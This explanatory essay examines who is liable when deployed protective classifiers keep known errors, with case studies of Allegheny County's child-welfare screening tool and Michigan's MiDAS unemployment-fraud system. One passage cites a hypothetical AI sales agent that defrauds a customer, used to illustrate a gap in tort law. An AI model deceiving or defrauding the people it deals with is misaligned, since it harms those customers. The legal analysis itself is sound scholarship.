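# Who is liable when a deployed protective classifier has an error that cannot easily be fixed

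## What protective classifiers do, why known errors stay, and the grounds of liability

A protective classifier is a system that flags people, transactions or content to prevent harm. Some are models trained on past examples, and others are rules written by people. Banks use them to stop fraudulent payments, child-welfare agencies to help decide which families to investigate, online platforms to find images of abuse, and AI companies to refuse dangerous requests. All of them produce both false positives, which are harmless cases they flag, and false negatives, which are harmful cases they miss.

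Operators expect a certain number of these mistakes but cannot predict where most of them will occur. A known error is a recurring mistake that the operator has measured or that someone has reported to it. For example, if a fraud filter blocks customers whenever they move house, that is a known error once the bank has noticed the pattern. Operators often keep running a classifier with a known error because fixing it would be slow or expensive, or would let more harm through. The legal question is who is liable for the damage the error causes while it remains.

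Four parties have a stake in who is liable. The developer builds and supplies the classifier. The deployer, which may be the same company, uses it to make or guide decisions. The person wrongly flagged may lose a payment, an account, a benefit or their reputation. The person left unprotected suffers the fraud or abuse that the classifier missed. These last two seldom have any say in the design, and a design change that helps one often hurts the other.

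### How a threshold moves harm

A classifier typically gives each case a score and flags every case that scores above a set threshold. Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. At one threshold, the classifier detects 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). It catches 95 harmful messages, misses 5, and flags about 5,000 harmless ones. About 98 of every 100 flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because harmful messages are so rare.

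Now the platform raises the threshold, which lowers detection to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.1%. The classifier flags about 1,000 harmless messages, 4,000 fewer than before, and lets 30 harmful ones through, 25 more than before. It is no better at telling harmful from harmless. The platform has shifted harm from senders to recipients, avoiding 160 wrong flags for each additional harmful message delivered. That is probably a good trade if the harmful messages are advertisements for fake watches, but it may be a terrible one if they are threats from a violent former partner.

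Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, makes a similar point about software that reads medical scans. A missed tumour usually does more damage than an unnecessary follow-up, but a tool that raises too many false alarms becomes impractical, and no single measure of accuracy can determine the right balance. A claimant who complains of too many errors therefore has to say which kind, because the deployer can often answer that reducing one kind would have increased the other.

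### The possible repairs, and why retraining is expensive

Moving the threshold is only the cheapest of the things a deployer can do about a known error. Roughly in order of rising cost, it can:

1. change the threshold;
2. add an exception rule, so that the classifier always passes or always ignores some named kind of case;
3. correct the input data, where the classifier is working properly on a wrong record;
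4. put human reviewers between the flag and its consequences;
5. retrain the model on new or corrected data, then test and release it;
6. replace the classifier with a different system;
7. withdraw it and do without the protection.

The order can change, because reviewers' wages can exceed the cost of retraining within a year or two. Withdrawal comes last because it allows the harm that the classifier would have stopped, even though switching a system off costs almost nothing.

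An interim measure is anything short of a full repair that reduces harm for the time being, and it can stay in place for years. In 2015, Google Photos, an app that labels pictures, tagged two Black people as gorillas. Google then stopped the app from applying that label to anything, and The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) found the block still in place eight years later. Exception rules are also imprecise and can create new false positives. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes the same app blocking searches for "cannabis" in places where it is legal.

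Retraining causes most of the trouble. The most visible thing it requires is computing time. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) adds the experts who deploy and maintain the new model, the work of collecting and cleaning data, and the higher risk that generally comes with a new release. Labels are a particular difficulty for protective classifiers. To learn from its mistakes, a model needs cases that somebody has labelled with the right answer. But when a bank blocks a payment, nobody sees whether it would have been fraudulent, and when a filter misses an abusive message, the mistake may come to light only if the victim reports it.

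Testing comes next, because a new model can fix one error and introduce another. Engineers call this a regression, and in a protective system it may mean that the new model misses some kind of harm that the old one caught. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, includes regressions among the drawbacks of retraining, and *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) lists validation, governance and disruption to users. Governance can mean waiting weeks for a compliance department or a regulator to approve the new version. A deployer that bought its classifier may have neither the training data nor the right to alter the model. It must then ask the developer for the change, but the developer may have many other customers who are satisfied with the current version, and the contract may charge for the change as new work.

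Katz, who leads a forecasting team at Airbnb, turns such costs into a rule. The churn cost is what a firm spends by retraining a model that did not need it. The bias cost is what the firm loses by keeping a model that did. The firm should retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost,

where P(shift) is the probability that the process behind the data has changed. In his illustration the churn cost is about $1,000 and stale forecasts lose $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. Regol and colleagues work over a fixed planning period. If one retraining costs *c*, one error costs *e* and the model makes *N* predictions in each interval, their formula implies that a retraining pays only when it lowers the error rate, added up over the intervals that remain, by more than *c*/(*eN*). The sooner the operator means to replace the system, the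 harder that is to achieve.

Both rules are sound as accounting, but their results depend on whose losses the firm counts. Katz's examples of bias cost are the expense of holding inventory and revenue lost on mispriced promotions. Regol and colleagues illustrate *e* with the cost of failing to detect a fraudulent transaction. None of these examples includes the loss to an honest customer whose payment the bank refused. The firm could add that loss to the calculation, but it has little reason to do so unless the customer complains, leaves or sues. A firm can therefore follow either rule correctly and still leave in place an error that causes outsiders losses greater than the cost of repair. Liability is one way to make the firm count those losses.

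### The grounds of liability

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. According to Herbosch, a claimant in American law must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the claimant harm. Software developers' two main duties are to develop reliable software and to give users adequate instructions for relying on it. A deployer's duty depends on its relation to the person harmed. A doctor owes patients a duty whether or not a machine helps with the diagnosis, but it is less certain whether a duty exists in lending, hiring or policing. The duty is broad for injury to people and property. An essay in Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and that the duty exists without a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

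Foreseeability is easier to prove in a negligence claim when the error is known. Some scholars doubt that negligence law suits AI, because they think nobody can foresee what an unpredictable model will do. Herbosch replies that the law requires only the category of harm to be foreseeable, not the specific event. A claimant hardly needs this argument if the operator already has a report of the error.

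The kind of loss is a harder obstacle. Wrong flags mostly harm people's finances, reputation and peace of mind, and negligence law gives those interests little protection. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. He argues that under existing doctrine the developer owed the customer no duty and nobody would be liable. He calls this a remedial black hole and proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases in which a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Such a rule would probably cover a false public accusation more easily than a quietly frozen account.

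The person left unprotected may have suffered a bodily injury, which courts treat more seriously. But somebody else inflicted it, and American courts are generally reluctant to hold a defendant liable for failing to stop a third party unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

Under strict product liability, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even without proof that it was careless. Another essay in Lawfare describes this approach as promising for AI because courts can focus on the product itself and need not investigate a developer's opaque practices. American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page about an American Law Institute project, explains that a manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Under the most common test, a product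 has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The third kind, failure to warn, is the omission of reasonable instructions or warnings. The tests for design and warnings depend so heavily on what was reasonable that they are close to negligence.

For a known error, failure to warn may be the simpler claim, since a warning costs little and the developer knew what to warn about. Herbosch also argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so the claimant would not have to propose a better design.

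Product liability has gaps too. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, though the European Union's product rules now cover software. The doctrine also presupposes a sale. A platform that builds a classifier and runs it on its own users has not sold it to anyone. On Herbosch's account, a developer that operates the system itself and charges for the output looks more like a service provider. American product liability also does not cover purely economic loss, which is what many wrongly flagged people have suffered.

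Statutes add duties that depend on neither doctrine. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), by NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes how four federal enforcement bodies declared that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. For instance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to explain a credit denial even when an algorithm is involved. The Federal Trade Commission has secured the destruction of algorithms that companies developed from unlawfully obtained data. Ramakrishnan notes that California has barred defendants from claiming in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

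Contracts mostly move the cost between developer and deployer. A developer may cap its liability at the fees it received, or require the deployer to cover any claims. Such terms do not bind someone outside the contract whom the classifier wrongly flagged, but they can leave the deployer paying for a loss it had no technical means of preventing. NTIA cites a 2023 White House proposal for legislation to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract.

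Finally, immunity bars a claim even when the claimant can show harm and fault. Governments and their officials have several forms of immunity, and section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from many claims over content they carry or remove. A public agency or social network can therefore be careless with a known error without being liable for the harm.

### What reasonable care requires

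Where negligence does apply, much of the argument over a known error is about breach: did reasonable care demand a repair? The federal appeals judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), gave the best-known way of answering. In January 1944 a tug was moving barges in New York Harbor when a group of six broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat. But the barge's attendant had left the evening before, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

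B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight. It blamed the attendant's absence only for the sinking, not for the drifting, so the owner could recover all of the collision damage but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. This division suits known errors fairly well, because a deployer may have had no reasonable way to prevent the error and still be liable for the part of the harm that somebody on watch would have stopped.

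Deployers will probably also point to what the rest of their trade does. Hand (1932) addressed that defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The masters' own radio sets did not work, so they missed an evening forecast that would have persuaded a prudent sailor to take shelter. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and the courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He did not strictly need so broad a rule, because only some carriers had radios and there was no settled custom to override.

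Many firms retrain their classifiers on a fixed schedule. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* describes this practice as easy to schedule but rarely a decision rule, and Katz criticizes teams that decide when to retrain based on how often they have done so in the past. In court, following this common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a claimant can rebut it by showing that a better precaution was available and cheap.

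Herbosch applies Hand's test to AI. On this view, a deployer may rely on an imperfect system if the cost of further training or oversight would be out of proportion to the expected improvement, but is negligent if it omits such precautions when they are not unduly burdensome. Katz's inequality is the same test with both sides divided by L, except that Hand's L includes losses to other people.

A classifier might have a known error that costs the people it wrongly flags $200,000 a month. Retraining would cost $2 million, and the deployer will replace the whole system in six months. Because the error recurs every month, P is close to one, and P × L is the harm that a repair would prevent. Retraining would prevent at most $1.2 million of harm over the six months, and less if the work takes two months, so the formula does not require it. Human review of the flags would cost $60,000 a month and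 prevent $160,000 of harm, provided that the reviewers examine each case. On these figures, a deployer that does neither is negligent because it failed to have the flags reviewed.

The result depends on the replacement date. Without review, retraining breaks even at ten months. With review, retraining that made the reviewers unnecessary would save $100,000 a month ($60,000 in reviewer costs and $40,000 in remaining harm), so it breaks even only at twenty months. Interim measures thus weaken the case for a full repair, which is one legitimate reason they last. They can also lead to endless delay. A deployer that promises replacement in six months, and renews the promise three times, runs the error for two years at a total cost of $2.4 million, although each decision looked defensible when it was made. A court would do well to ask whether the replacement date was ever realistic.

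Suspending a classifier ends the wrong flags at once, but the fraud or abuse it would have caught counts toward B, the burden of precaution. Ramakrishnan counts it among the merits of negligence that courts can consider benefits to people other than the developer, whereas stricter liability might lead developers to hold back useful functions.

The inequality leaves some things out. A loss of $200,000 a month could mean $10 each for 20,000 customers or $10,000 each for 20, and the formula treats the two alike. The result would also be the same if all 20 belonged to one ethnic group, though that might matter a great deal under discrimination law. Lenders must explain credit denials even when doing so is expensive. There is also no agreed dollar value for L when a family is wrongly separated or a person is wrongly arrested. Katz concedes a milder version of this problem in business, where the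 calculation can make a disagreement over diffuse or contested losses explicit but cannot resolve it.

The formula also determines only who was careless. In the example, review still leaves $40,000 of harm a month, or $240,000 by the time the new system arrives. Under negligence, the wrongly flagged people bear all of it. Herbosch argues on economic grounds that developers and deployers should generally bear such losses, because the victims can do nothing to avoid them. He makes an exception for systems whose benefits go largely to the public, where he would let insurance or public money cover part of the cost. The exception fits a child-welfare score better than a bank's fraud filter, which saves the bank money.

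These calculations all rest on figures that mostly come from the operator. If a deployer never measures its false positives, a claimant has no estimate like the $200,000 one to cite. Ramakrishnan expects the prospect of liability to discourage developers of the most advanced AI from investigating and disclosing their systems' risks, and he concludes that regulation before harm occurs is needed as well as liability. NTIA observes that people may not recognise that an AI system harmed them, and that those who do may struggle to prove it.

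## Child welfare: wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. For more than two years, the tool sometimes showed staff the wrong score. Researchers later measured how staff responded to those wrong scores. The families never saw any scores, which makes any claim for damages very hard to prove.

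### How the tool scores a family

A call screener at the county's hotline decides whether each report of suspected maltreatment needs an investigation. State law requires one for alleged abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters only for reports of other problems, such as poor housing, truancy or a parent's drug use. Before 2016, screeners searched the county's records by hand. An earlier version of the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites an analysis which found that screeners in that period turned away 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

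Researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the tool for the county. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version. The developers fitted two models to reports from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimated the probability that the county would place a child outside the home, and the other estimated the probability of a further call about the child. Both used records of everyone named in the report, including past child-welfare contact, public benefits, criminal justice, mental health and substance use. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5% of past cases. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

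If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could then close it without an investigation only if a supervisor agreed.

Later versions dropped the second model and predict only whether the county will remove the child from home within two years. Even among children who receive the top score of 20, the county removes fewer than half, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's audit *The Devil is in the Details*. The county's current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, although the model predicts removal, not harm. If the county removes a high-scoring child without good reason, the high score still counts as a correct prediction, so comparing scores with what the county later did cannot reveal all of the tool's mistakes.

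### The fault and its missing dates

The scoring fault arose in the live database queries that collected the tool's inputs. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a person with a long history in the county's records could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified the wrong inputs by recalculating them afterwards. Some mismatches were not due to the fault, for instance when the county later named a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but others were wrong by enough to cross the threshold of 18, in either direction.

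In the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the county confirmed that the fault had lasted more than two years and said it had since been fixed. The 2020 study also describes the fault as resolved, but neither source gives the date it was found or fixed. If the fault began when the tool was launched, it lasted until at least August 2018.

The researchers praise the county for being open with them, and remark that organisations seldom disclose such faults, though they are common. But the county's policy was to keep scores within call screening, so a family had no way of learning that its own score had been wrong.

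The missing dates matter for liability because the fault ran for "more than two years", but the county may have known about it for only a small part of that time. For the period before the discovery, liability depends on whether reasonable care required the county to look for faults. A suitable check would have compared a sample of live inputs with the same inputs recalculated from the records, a small burden for an agency deciding whether to investigate families.

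Once the county knew about the fault, it needed to correct some queries but not retrain the model. It has not published the cost, but this is normally among the cheaper repairs. In the meantime, the county could have sent screeners a notice to check the records themselves. A repair within a few days would be easy to defend, but leaving the fault in place for a year would probably fail Learned Hand's test, which weighs the burden of preventing harm against the expected harm.

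### What screeners did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared screeners' decisions before the tool was deployed (January 2015 to July 2016) and after (August 2016 to December 2017). They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

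Screeners did respond to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but they changed which reports they chose. Among reports whose correctly calculated score made investigation mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also did not always follow the tool. They investigated only 66% of the reports it labeled as mandatory to investigate, and only 57% of those whose correct score would not have triggered that label. Scores that were too low misled them less. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real signs of risk.

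These results give some support to human review as an interim measure. They come from trained staff making real decisions, and no ethics board would approve an experiment that deliberately gave staff wrong scores. Screeners were good at spotting families whose scores were too low. When scores were too high, the researchers found no comparable correction except in the top band, where the investigation rate was still 57%. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, since many were probably borderline cases. Even so, review did more for children whose risk the tool had underestimated than for families it had wrongly flagged.

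The screeners were also unusually well placed to catch the errors. They had the call itself and the county's record system, which still held the correct information where the tool had read zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same faulty inputs would have little basis for correcting it.

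Human review did not expose the fault either. Screeners overrode wrong scores one at a time without realising that a fault in the system was causing them. The researchers suggest that staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but they add that staff might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records. A deployer that relies on review should therefore count the overrides and look for patterns in them.

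Among reports that should have been mandatory, the investigation rate was roughly the same whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that screeners' loose reliance on the tool limited the fault's effect, but also that, for these families, the score added little to what the screeners already knew.

### Disputed design choices and the county's replies

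Most criticism of the tool concerns what it does by design. The ACLU audited a version in use in 2021, using its weights and county data. Among people whose inputs were otherwise identical, it found scores up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator in the report had a behavioural health record. The records come from public agencies, so a parent who pays for private therapy will probably not appear in them.

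The auditors then retrained the model without behavioural health data, and its accuracy hardly changed. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom the county removed from home above one whom it did not, fell by less than 0.01. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Among households with such a record, it would also have cut the share that the tool labelled high risk by more than 10%. These records appeared in 27% of reports involving Black households and 9% of other reports.

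The audit also criticises giving a family the score of its highest-scoring child. Under the rules then in force, this method labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, defends the use of health records. She told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that ignores parental mental health and substance use. She may well be right, but the audit suggests that the model ranks children almost as well without the records. If so, the county gains little from a feature that raises some disabled parents' scores.

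The county accepts that the fault was an error, so a claim over it would depend on when the county should have found and fixed it. Someone who challenges one of these design choices must show that the choice was unlawful, most plausibly under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by local government.

The county's main reply to critics is that people make the decisions. The Associated Press reported Carnegie Mellon University research which found that, from August 2016 to May 2018, the tool's scores would have made investigation mandatory for 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect and 20.8% of white children. Erin Dalton, the director of the county's Department of Human Services, called this a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff used the tool. Her objection has some merit, because the same research found that screeners reduced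 the disparity. The county also objected that the data were old, but the researchers reached many of the same conclusions with newer data. In May 2022, the county published a rebuttal of what it considered inaccuracies in the Associated Press article.

Later evaluations are more favourable to the tool. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* summarises a 2023 study that the county commissioned from Stanford University. The study compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. Screeners had become less likely to investigate low-risk children and substantially more likely to investigate high-risk ones, and the county removed fewer children within six months of a report. The racial gap in investigations narrowed by 32%, but this was not statistically significant. A separate study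 with a different method found a statistically significant narrowing of 46%.

This is reasonable evidence that the tool and the policy changes made alongside it together improved decisions. The comparison leaves out the tool's first three years, so it provides no evidence about the fault. Most of the later period also fell during the pandemic.

The county still uses the tool. According to the ACLU, the version in use in 2023 was the third, which again included diagnoses of behavioural and mental health disorders. The county's current page does not give a version number.

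### Proving harm from an undisclosed score

A family that wanted compensation for the fault would first need to know that its score was wrong. The Associated Press found that the county does not let families or their lawyers see scores. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, recalled that a judge once demanded a family's score and the county resisted, saying it did not want to influence the case. Dalton opposes telling parents because she worries this could discourage them from seeking services. Her concern has some basis, because using public services leaves records that can feed the score. But disclosure is feasible. In Colorado, Douglas County said it would share scores on request, and Larimer County planned to share them if it adopted a similar tool it was testing.

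A family that obtained its score would also have to show that the screener would otherwise have closed the report. In the study, screeners investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly displayed as mandatory. If they would have investigated 45% of these without the label, which is the average for all reports, the label caused 12 of every 57 investigations, or about one in five. The true proportion is probably lower, because families near the threshold for that label were more likely than average to be investigated anyway. A civil claimant generally has to show that causation is more likely than not, so none of these families could succeed on these numbers alone.

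If a child was removed from the family, more decisions came between the score and the removal. A different social worker investigates, and a judge rules on custody. Dalton makes this point when she says a court case has "attorneys on both sides and a judge". Brian Chor, a child-welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, replied that the hotline decision matters most because an investigation raises the chance of removal. He is surely right about the risk, but a court would still ask whether the investigator and the judge had reasons independent of the score.

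If the county left a child in danger because of a low score, the child would have similar trouble proving a case. Courts are also generally reluctant to hold a defendant liable for harm done by somebody else.

### The Hackney lawsuit

The best-known lawsuit linked to the tool rests on other grounds. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have intellectual disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to a doctor in 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) recounts what followed, largely from the couple's complaint. A hospital admitted the baby with dehydration and malnutrition. In November someone told a hotline that the parents had intellectual disabilities and did not appear to understand how often to feed her. Eight days later a county supervisor took her into foster care.

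The couple sued in February 2024. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* lists the defendants as the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors. The couple accuse them of disability discrimination, conspiracy and due process violations. They allege that caseworkers gave misleading evidence, suppressed favourable reports, ignored court orders and withheld services the parents needed. Neither Ward nor WPXI reports any allegation about the tool.

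Other removal cases in the county are similar. In *Scholl v. Pavilonis* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the plaintiffs sued a caseworker, her supervisor, a senior official and the county over an emergency removal. Caseworkers in such suits often claim immunity for their part in bringing a case to family court. The county is liable under federal civil-rights law only for its own policies or customs. A challenge to the tool would fit best as a claim against the county, which adopted the tool and set the score that triggers an investigation.

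The claim that the tool played a part in the Hackneys' case comes from Frank, who represented them in family court. She told the ABA Journal that when they asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker answered, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." According to the county's earlier page, nobody uses or shares the score beyond call screening. If the quote is accurate, either staff had used or shared the score more widely than the county's policy allowed, or the caseworker misdescribed the reason for the removal. The scoring fault is an unlikely explanation, because De-Arteaga and colleagues had described it as resolved the year before.

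Frank also filed a complaint with the US Justice Department and says that it opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment.

In April 2026 NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against needless removals, reported, citing WPXI, that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the Hackneys' lawsuit. Such a ruling means the allegations could support a claim if true, but it does not decide whether they are true. NCCPR predicts that the algorithm "will be on trial" too unless the parties settle, though the reported claims do not go that far. The ruling does let the case move towards the exchange of evidence, in which the Hackneys' lawyers could ask for the family's score and the records behind it.

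## Benefit fraud: Michigan's false accusations and Amsterdam's abandoned model

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency built a system that could flag people for suspected fraud and then take their wages with almost no human involvement, whereas in Allegheny County a screener, an investigator and a judge all stood between a wrong score and the removal of a child. From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of them wrong.

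Agency staff wrote the rules for MiDAS as "logic trees", which are branching if-then instructions, and the software company FAST Enterprises coded them. In December 2020 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS did not learn from data, so repairing it did not require retraining. The agency only had to change some rules or stop the software from applying them without review.

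### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

The process started when a claimant's statements to the agency did not match other records. The agency itself caused some of these mismatches. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the agency had failed to convert data accurately from its previous system, which was thirty years old, and that MiDAS did not take in some recently submitted paper documents.

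Other mismatches arose because MiDAS could divide a person's earnings for a quarter equally among its 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading. Suppose a woman earns $9,535 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and collects benefits of $362 a week for the other seven. She truthfully reports no earnings for those seven weeks. Averaging assigns her about $733 for every week, so she appears to have hidden wages seven times. The agency demands the $2,534 in benefits back and adds a penalty of four times that amount, $10,136, for a total of $12,670.

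The weekly amounts in this example come from the case of Khadija Cole, who sued the agency. In its notice to her, the agency listed her wages as $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and demanded $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that she reported honestly. But few people earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks while claiming unemployment benefits, and the district court accepted the figures as evidence of averaging.

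After finding a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. The form did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that silence would count against them. If the claimant did not answer, the software's rules produced a finding of intentional fraud. Certain answers had the same result, even when the claimant also indicated that any false statement was unintentional. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but the software could not assess it.

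MiDAS then issued notices of the finding and a demand for payment. Claimants who did not appeal within 30 days received a second demand. The system could then intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could garnish their wages. Many people missed the deadline because MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, and they had no reason to check accounts they had stopped using.

Accounts differ on how hard the agency tried to reach them. Gilman, drawing on the plaintiffs' early allegations, writes that the agency sent no emails or letters telling people to check their accounts. Later evidence in the lawsuit shows that it sent general emails to people who had chosen online correspondence and posted forms to the last known address of the others. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, admitted deleting some of the emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency took little notice of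 returned mail. Several of its letters to another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, came back undeliverable while it was collecting nearly $6,000 from her.

Staff opened some of the cases and could decide them, but they used the same logic trees as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire still led to a finding of fraud. In Mendyk's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings, but the records show that the system closed her cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

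### How many findings were wrong

In *Automated Stategraft*, Kohl counts more than 60,000 fraud determinations and 40,000 people wrongly accused. Kohl, a law professor, has represented some of them. Gilman puts the number of people accused, rightly or wrongly, at more than 40,000.

The best-known figure is a 93% error rate from a review of about 22,000 findings, which would mean roughly 20,500 were wrong. A federal appeals court said Michigan's Auditor General conducted the review, but Gilman says the agency itself did. Kohl applies the rate to all 60,000 determinations, which would imply about 56,000 errors and does not fit easily with her own figure of 40,000 people. It is safer to apply the 93% rate only to the reviewed findings.

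A high proportion of wrong flags may be tolerable if each flag only has to lead to a quick check, as with the message filter imagined earlier. MiDAS flags were treated as findings of fraud and led to penalties, some above $187,000. The state also criminally charged 186 people and later dropped the charges. It is unclear how many of the accused went bankrupt, since Gilman gives both "more than a thousand" and "over 11,000".

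### Who knew, and what it would have cost to stop

The earliest warning may have come from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. In its March 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not determine whether he had told Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, her predecessor, or both. Gilman argues that by 2014 the cases reaching administrative judges were enough to alert the agency. One judge called the agency's evidence in one case laughable.

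Moffett-Massey testified that she had been unaware of any real problem. In August 2015 she had the automatic fraud decisions switched off because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor warned her in September that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, she still defended the decisions as lawful, replying that her staff could find no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

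The vendors also had some knowledge of the problems. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that managed the project, had recommended income spreading when the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. It had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. But it advised that an examiner should review the system's decisions and that the questionnaire should make clear that a reply was required, and the agency followed neither recommendation. The district court concluded that CSG had certainly learned of the problems by June 2015, when the Auditor General published a report. Kohl reports that the vendor that built MiDAS recalled the agency asking for a shutdown only after bad press.

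Stopping the automatic decisions required only an instruction from the director, but having people decide the cases instead was harder. According to Gilman, the agency had laid off a third of its staff when it adopted MiDAS, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Over two years, the system produced more fraud cases than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades.

Even so, review was probably affordable. Sixty thousand findings over 22 months is about 2,700 a month. If each took two hours to review, the agency would have needed about 34 full-time examiners, costing a little over $6 million for the whole period at an assumed $100,000 a year each. The state later refunded $20.8 million to people it had wrongly accused, which doesn't include the harm from their evictions and ruined credit. A court applying Learned Hand's test should also be reluctant to count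 the full cost of rehiring as a burden, since the agency created much of that cost by dismissing the staff who had done this work.

The agency could also have suspended collection while it examined a sample of findings, which would have required far fewer people. It had a financial reason not to hurry. Kohl reports that the state's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

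Human review would not have been enough if reviewers had followed the same rules. The plaintiffs alleged that about half of the fraud findings were still wrong after people became involved. Examiners needed the authority to ask whether a claimant had meant to deceive, and a file that included the claimant's account.

### Why officials paid nothing and vendors paid little

In March 2017, Cahoo and others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in *Cahoo v. SAS*. They brought claims under Michigan tort law and the US Constitution, but no jury considered whether the agency had been careless. After several rulings, the only remaining claim was that the defendants had taken the plaintiffs' property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to be heard.

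The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, refused to dismiss the due process claim on this ground. The plaintiffs had alleged that MiDAS ended benefits and seized money without a prior hearing. Supreme Court precedents already required a hearing before the state stops welfare payments, and the judges saw no reason to treat a computer's decision differently.

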